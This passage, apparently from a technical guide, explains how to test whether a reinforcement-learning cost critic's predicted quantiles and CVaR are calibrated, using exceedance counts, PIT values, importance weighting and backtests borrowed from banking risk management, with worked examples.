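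Missing data makes the comparison even weaker. Fujimoto and colleagues describe two states without rewards, where the data contain only the step from the first to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, predictions of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second fit that step perfectly, but both should be zero. The problem also appeared in standard benchmarks. With a million steps from the policy under evaluation, the method that minimised Bellman error directly had the lowest Bellman error, and a method trained on complete observed returns had the highest. The ranking by true error was different.

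These results are about means, but the argument also applies to quantiles. A PIT calculated from the critic's next prediction checks whether two predictions agree, and both can miss the same rare collision.

### How many independent outcomes there are

One hundred episodes of 1,000 steps contain 100,000 states, each with a prediction and an observed future cost, but they provide far fewer than 100,000 independent tests. A collision at step 900 adds to the future cost of every earlier state in that episode, so if the critic did not predict it, hundreds of predictions may be wrong for the same reason.

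A standard formula from survey statistics says that N outcomes carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of outcomes per episode and r is the average correlation between two outcomes from the same episode. With m = 1,000 and r = 0.5, the 100,000 outcomes are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. Suppose 6% of the outcomes exceed a predicted 95% quantile. If they are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points and the critic appears to fail by a wide margin. The correct standard error is about 1.5 points, so 6% is within sampling error of the expected 5%. Discounting lowers the correlation between outcomes from distant states, but neighbouring states still share most of their future costs.

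The simplest remedy is to use one state per episode. The engineer can draw a step number at random before each episode and discard the episode if it ends before that step. Each visited state is then equally likely to be selected. Picking a random state after the episode ends would give too much weight to states in short episodes, which in many tasks are the ones that end in an accident.

Whether a critic is calibrated depends on which states it is tested on. It may pass on states drawn from whole episodes and fail on start states. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025), a paper from outside reinforcement learning, similarly defines the calibration of a single fitted predictor relative to a distribution of inputs.

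The other remedy keeps all the states and resamples whole episodes. The engineer draws 100 episodes with replacement from the original 100, recalculates the exceedance rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the recalculated rates is an estimate of the uncertainty. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) compared resampling episodes with resampling individual steps in Cliff Walking, a small grid task with rewards. Resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of the estimation error, while resampling steps gave an irregular and incorrect one.

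*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a third method for small problems, which fits a model to the recorded steps and generates new episodes from it. This method uses the data more efficiently because it combines information from different episodes, but its uncertainty estimate then depends on the model. None of these methods can produce a type of accident that the data don't contain.

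### Costs that are mostly zero, whole numbers or capped

Suppose the cost is the number of collisions and an episode ends at the third. A critic predicts no collisions with probability 0.90, one with 0.06, two with 0.03 and three with 0.01, and these probabilities are exactly right. The 95% quantile is 1, because the probability of at most one collision is 0.96. Costs exceed 1 in only 4% of episodes, so a test that uses 5% as the expected rate would reject this perfect critic given enough episodes. The test should compare the observed rate with the critic's predicted probability of a cost above 1, which is 0.04.

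The PIT has the same trouble with ties. Every episode without a collision has a PIT of 0.90, and one with a single collision has a PIT of 0.96, so 10% of the values lie above 0.95 instead of 5%. The randomised PIT from the first section repairs this. For whole-number costs, with F(y) the predicted probability of a cost up to y and v a random number between 0 and 1,

PIT = F(y − 1) + v × (F(y) − F(y − 1))

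For an episode with one collision and v = 0.35, this gives 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.06 = 0.921. Over many episodes, one-sixth of the single-collision cases give values above 0.95. These make up 1% of all episodes, and the 4% with more collisions bring the total to 5%, as expected for a correct distribution. The formula printed in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) starts from F(y) instead of F(y − 1), apparently by mistake, and can give values above 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits the randomised version to Brockwell and notes that it gives uniform values for any correct distribution, with or without jumps.

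Randomising adds noise, so two engineers can get different results from the same episodes. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) removes the noise by averaging over every possible v. Each episode with one collision then counts as one-sixth of a value above 0.95. The paper finds that tests based on this version have more power.

CVaR needs similar care. The worst 5% of episodes here are the 1% with three collisions, the 3% with two, and 1% from those with one, so CVaR is (0.03 + 0.06 + 0.01)/0.05 = 2. Averaging only the costs above the quantile would incorrectly give 2.25.

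A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero. If it predicts a quantile of −0.01 where the cost is always zero, every episode counts as an exceedance. Rounding predictions to the nearest possible cost before the test prevents this. If the critic predicts costs as though episodes continued after the third collision, its predicted tail will look too heavy compared with the capped outcomes.

### Using episodes from another policy

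Sometimes fresh episodes are too dangerous or expensive to collect, and only episodes from an older policy are available. The usual correction is importance weighting, which gives each episode a weight w. Each step has a ratio, the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's, and w is the product of these ratios over the episode.

Multiplying costs by these weights gives the right mean but the wrong quantiles. Suppose a safe action has a cost of 10 and a risky one has a cost of 60. The old policy chose each half the time, and the new one chooses the safe action 90% of the time, so the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. The weighted costs are 18 for the safe action and 12 for the risky one, which reverses their order. They occur equally often, so their mean is 15, which is the new policy's true mean (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60). But the 95% quantile of the weighted costs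 is 18, while the new policy's is 60.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore weight the distribution function. Their estimate of the probability of a result up to x is

F(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of all episodes with a result up to x

In the example, F(10) = 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and F(60) = 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, which match the new policy's distribution exactly. The quantiles and CVaR can be computed from F. In a calibration test, the engineer would compare the weighted share of costs above 24, instead of the plain share, with 0.05.

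In a finite sample the weights don't add up to exactly 1. If 520 of 1,000 old episodes were safe, F(10) would be 0.936, and subtracting that from 1 would give 0.064 for the tail. Adding the weights of the 480 risky episodes directly gives 0.096, much closer to the true 0.10. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that counting above the threshold generally suits the upper tail and counting below it the lower tail. In a version of Cliff Walking with costs, counting above the threshold gave far better estimates of CVaR.

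A small estimation error can still change a quantile a lot. At level 0.90, the true quantile in the example is 10, but if F(10) is estimated as 0.899 instead of 0.900, the estimated quantile jumps to 60. The CVaR at tail share 0.10 barely changes, from 60 when the estimated share of risky episodes is 0.10 or more to 59.5 when it is 0.099.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for one-step problems. It shows that the error in CVaR is at most the largest error in F times the maximum cost, divided by the tail share. No such bound holds for quantiles.

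Chandak and colleagues also give bounds that hold with a chosen probability. They calculate a confidence interval for F at several values of x, then bound F everywhere else using the fact that it never decreases. For an upper bound on the CVaR of cost, the engineer takes the lowest F that the intervals allow, which moves as much probability as possible to high costs. Suppose F is at least 0.92 at a cost of 24 and at least 0.98 at 60, and the maximum cost is 1,000. The worst case puts 2% of episodes at 1,000 and the next 3% at 60, so the bound on CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes is (20 + 1.8)/0.05 = 436. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful against a limit of 30. A bootstrap version gave much tighter bounds in their experiments, but it lacks the guarantee.

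The method requires the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had a reasonable chance of taking any action the new one takes. Long episodes are the main obstacle. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the mean squared weight is 1.04 for one step, about 50 for 100 steps and about 10^17 for 1,000. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of old episodes by this figure gives the equivalent number of episodes collected with the new policy, so 1,000 old episodes of 100 steps are equivalent to about 20 new ones.

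Better statistics can't remove this problem in general. In their 2022 paper, Huang and colleagues derive a minimax lower bound, a limit on how well any estimator can do in the worst case. With enough episodes, the expected error in CVaR for the hardest distribution is at least

c × (D/ε) × √(mean squared weight/n)

where D is the maximum total, ε the tail share, n the number of episodes and c a constant. The constant can't be the same for every tail share, though. An estimate between 0 and D is never wrong by more than D, and the formula exceeds D when ε is small enough. At a fixed tail share, the bound still means that a mean squared weight 50 times larger calls for about 50 times as many episodes.

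Knowledge of the environment can help in less extreme cases. Huang and colleagues combine a fitted model with the weights, using the weighted data to correct the model's errors. This beat weighting alone in Cliff Walking and a diabetes simulator, both with 200 steps. With very little data, the model alone was sometimes better, but it estimated the upper tail of cost poorly. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) avoids weights. Its method works backwards from the last step, fitting each distribution to observed rewards plus samples from the distribution fitted for the next step. Its guarantee requires data that cover the states and actions of the new policy. The result is still a learned prediction, so it could share errors with the critic it is used to test.

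### Querying parts of a simulator separately

A simulator that can start from any chosen state and action can also save effort, because most steps in a complete episode occur in ordinary situations. Bourigault and colleagues' method, Tail-Influence Sampling, allocates more queries to the state-action pairs that matter most for CVaR. Their work concerns low returns, which correspond to high costs here. A later section covers the pitfalls of restarting.

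The method first queries every pair equally often in a small pilot and fits a model of what happens next. For each pilot observation, it calculates how far that observation would move the CVaR estimate, counting every stage of the episode at which the pair can occur. The standard deviation of these effects is the pair's influence, σ. A pair that receives a share s of N queries contributes σ²/(sN) to the variance of the estimate, and the total variance is smallest when the shares are proportional to σ. The method splits some queries evenly across pairs in case the pilot missed something, and calculates the final estimate from new queries only.

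In Cliff Walking, with episodes of 20 steps and a tail share of 0.1, the mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete episodes at the same number of simulated steps. The method needed 32% to 45% as many steps to reach the same accuracy. It also outperformed complete episodes in all 18 versions of an inventory problem with supply disruptions.

The gain depends on a few pairs having most of the influence. When Bourigault and colleagues made all pairs equally influential, the error was four to five times that of an even split, because the pilot used up queries and its noisy scores led to a poor split of the rest. A pilot can also miss a rare disaster, so that the pair causing it gets too few of the remaining queries. To guard against this, their "anchored" version averages each pair's share of the queries with a share based on how often the policy visits that pair. In tests on language-model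 workflows, the plain method sometimes did worse than an even split. The anchored version did much better, though complete episodes still did better in some cases.

Targeting the tail gains nothing when fewer than 5% of episodes have any cost and CVaR is taken over the worst 5%. The worst 5% then include every episode with a cost, so CVaR equals the mean divided by 0.05, and a test of the mean also tests CVaR. For example, if 3% of episodes have a cost and the mean over all episodes is 0.9, CVaR is 18.

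Tail-Influence Sampling provides a reference value to compare with a critic's CVaR, but it does not provide the whole-episode outcomes needed to count exceedances or calculate PIT values. Its theory also assumes a finite set of states that the engineer can list, so it does not cover most tasks that need a deep critic.

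## Counting how often costs exceed a predicted quantile

If a critic's 95% quantile is right, each fresh episode has a 5% chance of costing more than that. The simplest test counts the exceedances and calculates how unlikely that count would be if the quantile were right. Banks have checked their loss forecasts this way since the 1990s, and the evidence below on these tests comes from finance, not from cost critics.

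### The exact binomial test

Let n be the number of episodes, x the number of exceedances, and p the predicted probability of an exceedance, which is 0.05 at level 0.95. If the critic is right and the episodes are independent, the probability of exactly x exceedances is

P(x) = n!/(x!(n − x)!) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Adding these probabilities from the observed count upwards gives the p-value, the probability of at least that many exceedances from a correct critic. In the worked case, the critic predicts 50 exceedances in 1,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 6.9. The probability of 74 or more is about 0.0006. An engineer who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a correct critic would reject this one at 63 exceedances or more. (The threshold can't be 62, because a correct critic reaches 62 in 5.1% of samples.)

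The test makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution, but it needs one independent outcome per episode. For whole-number costs, p must be the probability that the critic actually assigns to exceeding the threshold. If the predicted quantile differs between episodes, the engineer compares each episode's cost with that episode's quantile. The test then checks only the overall rate of exceedance, so errors in different states can cancel.

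### Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test

The best-known alternative comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares the probability of the data at the observed rate, x/n, with their probability at the predicted rate, p:

LR = 2 × [x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))]

LR is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart in either direction. For a correct critic and a large sample, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the worked case,

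LR = 2 × [74 ln(74/50) + 926 ln(926/950)] = 2 × (29.0 − 23.7) = 10.6

The p-value is about 0.001. With 1,000 episodes, this test rejects the critic at 65 exceedances or more and also at 37 or fewer.

The approximation is poor when the critic predicts only a few exceedances. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a set of rules for banks, has supervisors count exceedances of a 99% quantile over 250 trading days. A correct forecast produces no exceedances in 8.1% of such samples. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, notes that Kupiec's formula is then undefined because it contains the logarithm of zero.

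With no exceedances, LR is 5.0 (taking 0 × ln 0 as zero, as is usual), and the test rejects the forecast. It also rejects at seven or more exceedances, which a correct forecast produces 1.4% of the time. The false-alarm rate is therefore 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. The exact binomial test avoids this problem and is just as fast to compute, so it is the better default for small counts.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

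A one-sided test is right when only an underestimate would change the decision. An engineer deciding whether a policy is safe enough to deploy wants to know whether costs exceed the quantile too often, and a one-sided test has more power to detect this than a two-sided one. The engineer has to choose the side before seeing the count, because choosing it to match the data and then testing at 5% roughly doubles the false-alarm rate.

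When too few costs exceed the predicted quantile during training, the policy loses reward. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 costs had exceeded 24, and that the exponential shape with mean excess 6 also held a little below 24. The true 95% quantile would then be 24 − 6 ln(0.05/0.02) = 18.5, and the true CVaR 24.5. The critic still predicts a CVaR of 30, so the multiplier is updated as if the limit were fully used, when 5.5 units of it are left. Once training has settled, the multiplier is roughly the extra reward that one more unit of permitted cost would bring, so at a multiplier of 0.50 the policy loses about 2.7 units of reward per episode.

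The same forecaster can overestimate risk in one period and underestimate it in another. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019) describes O'Brien and Szerszen's study of five large US banks. Tests rejected every bank's forecasts as too conservative in 2001–2006 and 2010–2014, and as not conservative enough in the crisis of 2007–2009. A one-sided test for underestimates would not have rejected the forecasts in the calm years. Similarly, a cost critic that underestimates costs in hard conditions could pass if it is tested only in easy ones.

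### How many episodes the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an error of a given size. Suppose the critic predicts an exceedance rate of p and the true rate is r, which is higher. A one-sided test at 5% then has 80% power with about

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(r(1 − r)))/(r − p)]²

The first term in the numerator comes from the margin needed to keep false alarms at 5%. The second is the further margin that puts 80% of samples from the faulty critic above the threshold. The formula gives these numbers of episodes:

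| Level of the quantile | Exceedances 1.2 times too frequent | 1.5 times | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,470 | 250 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 3,120 | 540 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 16,300 | 2,830 | 790 |
| 0.999 | 165,000 | 28,600 | 8,030 |

The number of exceedances matters more than the number of episodes. To detect an exceedance rate 1.5 times the correct one at a quantile level of 0.95 or above, the engineer needs enough episodes for a correct critic to produce about 28 exceedances. If the rate is twice the correct one, about 8 are enough. Testing a tail one-tenth the size therefore takes about ten times as many episodes, so testing a 99.9% quantile directly is infeasible with most simulators.

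The formula uses a normal approximation, so the engineer should use an exact test for small samples. With 150 episodes at level 0.95, the exact test must reject at 13 or more exceedances, because rejecting at 12 would raise the false-alarm rate to 7.4%. Its power to detect a doubled exceedance rate is then 75%, not 80%.

The previous section set the smallest error that matters at 3 units of CVaR. If the critic places the whole tail 3 units too low, the true exceedance rate in the worked case is 0.05 × e^(3/6) = 0.082, and the formula gives about 330 episodes. This calculation assumes that the critic has the tail's shape right and only its position wrong. Errors in shape can take far more episodes to detect, or be undetectable by counting exceedances.

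### Why a pass with few episodes says little

With 100 episodes and a predicted 0.95 quantile, the one-sided test rejects the critic if costs exceed the quantile in 10 or more episodes. A critic with a true exceedance rate of 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the expected 5%, still passes 78% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the critic passes 45% of the time.

Bank supervisors have the same difficulty. According to Campbell, Kupiec found that a year of daily data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a bank that reports its 97% quantile as its 99% quantile. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90%.

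The Basle Committee concluded that no single threshold was good enough. Rejecting forecasts with five or more exceedances in 250 days would reject 10.8% of correct forecasts and still accept 43.9% of those whose exceedances were twice as frequent as predicted. The Committee therefore set up three zones: up to four exceedances raise no concern, five to nine make the forecast doubtful, and with ten or more it is presumed faulty. A bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its predicted loss, and the multiple rises from 3 to as much as 4 as exceedances accumulate. For a cost critic, the natural response to a doubtful count is to collect more episodes, but the engineer has to plan for this in advance because repeated testing adds false alarms.

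A confidence interval is more informative than a report that the critic passed the test. If 7 of 100 costs exceed the quantile, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 2.9% to 13.9%, so the critic may be correct, or costs may exceed its quantile more than twice as often as predicted. The 74 exceedances in 1,000 episodes give an interval of 5.9% to 9.2%, which excludes the predicted rate of 5%. The true rate is probably less than double that prediction.

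An engineer who wants positive evidence that the critic is good enough should start by assuming that its error is at least as large as some tolerance, then test whether the data refute that assumption. Suppose the tolerance is a true exceedance rate of 7.5%. If the rate were that high, the probability of 61 or fewer exceedances in 1,000 episodes would be just under 5%. The critic therefore passes with 61 or fewer, and a correct critic does so about 95% of the time. Equivalently, the critic passes if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the rate is below 7.5%. In the worked case the limit is 8.9%, so the critic fails.

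This version needs about 610 episodes, slightly more than the ordinary test, to give a correct critic an 80% chance of passing. With 100 episodes, a critic passes only if there are two exceedances or fewer, and a correct critic passes just 12% of the time. Any count from 3 to 9 is inconclusive, because it shows neither that the critic is wrong nor that it is within the tolerance. With 1,000 episodes, the only inconclusive count is 62.

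### When nothing exceeds the threshold

An engineer may also want to bound the probability of an event that never happened in the test, such as a cost above 100. If the true probability is r, the chance of seeing no such event in n independent episodes is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 100 episodes without the event, its probability could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. One event raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

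For 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the bound on the probability that an episode contains a collision is 3/100, not 3/100,000. The bound applies only to the policy and conditions tested.

The bound makes an extreme quantile hard to check. To bound the exceedance rate of a 99.9% quantile below 0.1%, the engineer needs 2,995 episodes without an exceedance. A correct critic would average about three exceedances in that many episodes and has only a 5% chance of none. With a tolerance of 0.2%, about 1,500 episodes without an exceedance are enough, but a correct critic still has only a 22% chance of achieving that. Allowing a few exceedances and running more episodes gives a correct critic a better chance of passing.

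### Exceedances that come in clusters

Costs can exceed a critic's predicted quantile the right number of times in total even if the critic fails to predict periods of high risk. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that checking the overall rate is not enough when risk changes over time. His Markov test checks whether an exceedance is more likely immediately after another one.

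During deployment, a robot's cost could exceed its predicted 95% quantile in 50 of 1,000 consecutive episodes, and a binomial test would not reject the quantile. The exceedances could still be clustered. If 10 of the 50 episodes that followed an exceedance were exceedances themselves, the rate after an exceedance would be 20%, compared with 4.2% (40 of 950) after an ordinary episode. A wet floor that lasts for several episodes could produce this pattern if none of the critic's inputs reveal it.

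To test for it, let a be the exceedance rate after an exceedance, b the rate after an ordinary episode, and c the overall rate. With a = 0.20, b = 0.042 and c = 0.05, the statistic is

LR = 2 × [10 ln(a/c) + 40 ln((1 − a)/(1 − c)) + 40 ln(b/c) + 910 ln((1 − b)/(1 − c))] = 15.3

Without dependence in the sequence, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the evidence of clustering is strong. Adding Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the overall rate and of clustering, with a critical value of 5.99. If only the rate is wrong, or only clustering is present, the joint test is less likely to detect the problem than the separate test for it. For the same rates of 20% and 4.2%, Campbell reports that the Markov test alone detects the clustering in a year of daily data 56% of the time, compared with 50% for the joint test.

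The Markov test checks only whether an exceedance depends on the previous outcome. If exceedances recur every seventh episode, for example because the robot runs once a day and the floor is cleaned once a week, the test will probably miss the pattern. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) instead proposes a test based on the time between exceedances. In one simulation that Campbell cites, this test detected a faulty forecast 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the Markov test.

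These tests are useful only if the order of the outcomes is informative. When the engineer draws every episode independently from the same start states, the exceedances are independent by design, so a significant result would be a false alarm. In a deployment log, the exceedances may be dependent because conditions can persist from one episode to the next.

Predictions within an episode are also ordered, but neighbouring steps share most of their future costs, so their exceedances cluster and the Markov test would reject even a perfect critic. The test can work within an episode if each prediction covers a fixed number of steps, such as the next 50, and the engineer compares predictions 50 steps apart so that they share no costs.

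### What one count misses

If the critic predicts a 95% quantile of 24, a cost of 25 and a cost of 250 each count as one exceedance. When that quantile is right but the predicted mean excess is wrong, costs still exceed 24 in 5% of episodes, so the binomial test can't detect the error no matter how many episodes are run.

The count can even be lower than expected when a forecast underestimates the tail. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) compares a normal distribution with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, both scaled to the same mean and variance. The t distribution has a much heavier tail, and its mean beyond its own 97.5% quantile is 24% higher than the normal distribution's. Yet draws from it exceed the normal 97.5% quantile, 1.96, only 2.1% of the time, less than the predicted 2.5%. If costs followed the t distribution, a one-sided test based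 on this count would be more likely to pass the normal forecast than a correct one.

### Testing several quantiles at once

Kratz and colleagues therefore count exceedances at several levels together. The quantiles divide the possible costs into cells, and the engineer compares the number of costs in each cell with the number predicted. With N quantiles there are N + 1 cells, and Pearson's statistic is the sum over all of them of

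(observed − expected)²/expected

If the critic is correct, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. With one quantile, the test is equivalent to a two-sided test of the exceedance rate.

The critic in the worked case predicts that 950 of 1,000 costs will be at 24 or below, 31.6 between 24 and 30, and 18.4 above 30. The observed counts are 926, 42 and 32. The statistic is 0.6 + 3.4 + 10.1 = 14.1, with a p-value of 0.0009. With the threshold at 24 alone, the statistic is 12.1 and the p-value is 0.0005. The second threshold adds little here because the costs above 24 are divided nearly as the critic predicted, with 43% of them above 30 compared with the predicted 37%.

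The second threshold would matter much more if only 50 costs had exceeded 24 but 32 of them had still exceeded 30. Kupiec's statistic would then be zero, while Pearson's would be 15.9, with a p-value of 0.0003.

Kratz and colleagues also use a more powerful likelihood-ratio version. It converts the predicted probabilities to the scale of a normal distribution and checks whether shifting or stretching the distribution improves the fit to the observed counts. It has two degrees of freedom however many levels it uses. As the number of levels grows, it approaches a test based on PIT values in the tail.

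They simulated all of these tests on samples of 1,000 outcomes, using 10,000 samples to estimate each rejection rate. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each test rejected the forecast. The forecaster always predicted a normal distribution, while the true distribution had the same mean and variance and, in every row but the first, a heavier tail. The single-level test is a one-sided test of how many outcomes exceed the predicted 0.99 quantile, and the other tests use evenly spaced quantile levels from 0.975 upwards.

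| True distribution | True CVaR at level 0.975, relative to forecast | One level | Pearson, four levels | Likelihood ratio, four levels | Likelihood ratio, eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (forecast correct) | equal | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 17% higher | 33.0 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 24% higher | 22.3 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
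| Skewed Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% higher | 66.2 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 95.3 |

The advantage shrinks in small samples. With 250 outcomes, even the eight-level test detected the mildest of the three errors only 22% of the time, and its false-alarm rate rose to 6.5%. Kratz and colleagues recommend Pearson's test with four levels if simplicity matters most, and the likelihood-ratio test for samples of at least 500. Pearson's test gives too many false alarms with eight or more levels because some cells then have very small expected counts. Nass's correction rescales the statistic to match its true mean and variance when the forecast is correct, which largely removes the problem but slightly reduces power.

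Testing at extra levels helps less when the shape of the forecast is not the main problem. Campbell simulated a year of daily losses whose volatility changed over time. A forecast that assumed constant volatility failed Pearson's test at three levels 33.3% of the time and Kupiec's single-level test 25.5% of the time. A forecast based on the previous year's losses failed the two tests 14.8% and 11.8% of the time, respectively.

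These multilevel tests are two-sided, so the engineer has to look at the cells to see whether the critic's tail is too light or too heavy. The levels should also match how the prediction is used. For a penalty based on CVaR at tail share 0.05, all levels should be 0.95 or above. Campbell points out that adding moderate levels can lead a test to reject a forecast for errors that have little to do with extreme losses.

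Kratz and colleagues present the four-level test as an indirect test of expected shortfall (CVaR), which the average of the four quantiles approximates. For level 0.95, the quantiles are at 0.95, 0.9625, 0.975 and 0.9875. In the worked case, the critic predicts 24, 25.7, 28.2 and 32.3 at these levels. Their average is 27.6, below the critic's CVaR of 30, because each quantile is the lowest cost in its quarter of the tail. The gap is largest in the top quarter, where costs of 33 and 250 fall into the same cell.

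## Testing how far costs go beyond the quantile

In the worked case, the 74 costs above the predicted quantile of 24 average 33, so their mean excess is 9, while the critic predicts 6. The standard deviation of an exponential excess equals its mean, so if the critic is correct, the average of 74 excesses has a standard error of 6/√74 = 0.70. The observed mean excess is about 4.3 standard errors above the prediction, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 such samples would have a mean excess this large if the critic were correct.

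Exceedance counts don't measure how far costs go beyond the quantile. The tests below use this distance in different ways, and each misses different errors. The published results on these tests come from finance and weather forecasting, not from cost critics.

### Frequency times size

Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, combine the number of exceedances and their size in one statistic. For costs, with n episodes and tail share ε, it is

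Z = (sum of the costs above the predicted quantile)/(n × ε × predicted CVaR) − 1

(Their own formula treats losses as negative numbers, so it has the opposite sign.) If the critic is right, a share ε of episodes exceed the quantile and their costs average the CVaR, so Z is zero on average. It tends to be positive when the critic underestimates the tail. In the worked case,

Z = (74 × 33)/(1,000 × 0.05 × 30) − 1 = 2,442/1,500 − 1 = 0.63

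This is 1.48 × 1.10 − 1, where 1.48 is the ratio of observed to predicted exceedances (74/50) and 1.10 is the ratio of their average size to the predicted CVaR (33/30).

The worst 50 episodes average 36.7, which is 22% above the predicted CVaR. Z is larger because every extra exceedance adds its whole cost to the sum, even if it is only just above the quantile, so Z does not mean that the true CVaR is 63% above the prediction.

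When episodes begin in different states, the engineer divides each cost that exceeds the quantile by the CVaR predicted for that episode, adds up the results and divides by n × ε. If costs are whole numbers, an episode whose cost equals the quantile counts as a fraction of an exceedance. In the earlier collision example, where the quantile is 1, the worst 5% includes one-sixth of the single-collision episodes, so each counts as one-sixth of an exceedance.

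### A p-value by simulation

How much Z varies from sample to sample depends on the shape of the tail, so Acerbi and Szekely calculate the p-value by simulating from the forecast itself. In the worked case, the steps are:

1. For each of 1,000 imaginary episodes, decide at random, with probability 0.05, whether the cost exceeds 24.
2. For each exceedance, draw a cost from the critic's tail, which is 24 − 6 ln(U) with U random between 0 and 1.
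3. Calculate Z for this sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as high as the observed one.

The simulated values have a standard deviation of 0.14, and 5% of them are above 0.24. A value of 0.63 or more has a probability of about 2 in 100,000, so 10,000 simulations will probably produce none. The 3/n bound from the previous section then puts the p-value below 0.0003.

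If the critic takes the quantile level as an input, the engineer can carry out step 2 by drawing a level between 0.95 and 1 and evaluating the critic at that level. A critic with a fixed grid of quantile levels doesn't define the distribution between those levels or beyond the last one. The engineer has to choose a rule for filling these gaps before running the test, and the p-value depends on that rule.

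For 250 trading days and a tail share of 0.025, Acerbi and Szekely found that the 5% critical value stayed near 0.7 for most of the distributions they tried, so a bank could use 0.7 without running simulations. That value doesn't carry over to other designs. Z varies much more in their setting than in the worked case, because a correct forecast produces about 6 exceedances there, compared with 50 in the worked case. With a critical value of 0.7, the faulty critic in the worked case would pass.

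### Separating errors in frequency from errors in size

In the worked case, a typical exceedance costs 30, of which 24 is the quantile itself, so 96% of the variance of Z comes from the number of exceedances. Suppose the estimate gets the number of exceedances right, but the mean excess is 12 instead of 6. The true CVaR is then 36, a fifth over the limit, but Z averages only 0.20, and the test detects the error in about 40% of samples of 1,000 episodes.

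The two factors can also cancel. Forty exceedances that average 37.5 give Z = 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0. If the next ten costs are just below 24, the worst 50 episodes average 34.8.

Acerbi and Szekely also propose a test of the size of exceedances alone. It divides the average exceedance by the predicted CVaR and subtracts 1, which gives 0.10 in the worked case. The number of exceedances doesn't affect the test's average, so the test suits an engineer who has already tested that number.

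In a later paper, Acerbi and Szekely describe tests of CVaR that depend only weakly on the predicted quantile and have a bias of known sign. A standard formula for CVaR gives a statistic with these properties:

R = v + (1/ε) × the average over all episodes of max(0, y − v)

Here v is the predicted quantile and y the observed cost. The expected value of R is lowest when v is the true quantile, where it equals the true CVaR. A wrong quantile can therefore only raise R on average, and a small error in v has little effect because the expected value is nearly flat around its minimum. In the worked case, R = 24 + 20 × 0.074 × 9 = 37.3, slightly above the 36.7 from the worst 50 episodes. If the critic were right, R would be around 30 with a standard error of about 1.2, so the observed value is about 6 standard errors too high.

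The choice of test has a large effect on how many episodes the engineer needs. Suppose the true CVaR is 33, which is 3 units above the prediction, either because the whole tail lies 3 units higher or because the tail starts at 24 but has a mean excess of 9. A normal approximation gives these numbers of episodes for 80% power in a one-sided test at 5%:

| Test | Whole tail 3 units higher | Mean excess 9 instead of 6 |
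|---|---|---|
| Count of costs above 24 | 330 | no number is enough |
| Average size of exceedances | no number is enough | 680 |
| Z, frequency times size | 350 | 13,300 |
| R, quantile plus scaled excess | 680 | 1,320 |

The size test fails in the first column because an exponential tail has the same mean excess above any threshold. Running the count and size tests together, each at 2.5% to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, gives at least 80% power against either error with about 830 episodes. Running both tests is the better choice for a critic like this one, but R is more useful when the engineer wants to estimate how far off the CVaR itself is.

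Acerbi and Szekely's simulations show a similar pattern. Their third test converts PIT values back into losses through the predicted distribution and averages the worst of them. With one start state, this is the average of the worst 50 costs, which is 36.7. If the critic were correct, it would be 29.9 on average. The table shows how often each test rejected a wrong forecast in the simulations, with 250 outcomes, a tail share of 0.025 and a false-alarm rate just above 4%. The last column is for the test that counts exceedances of the 0.99 quantile.

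| True losses compared with the forecast | True CVaR | Size alone | Z | Third test | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, every loss 22% larger | 22% higher | – | 51.8 | 25.2 | 37.4 |
| Heavier tail, same variance | 23% higher | – | 12.3 | 49.1 | 12.0 |
| Heavier tail, correct 0.975 quantile | 29% higher | 70.3 | 19.6 | 59.8 | 20.7 |

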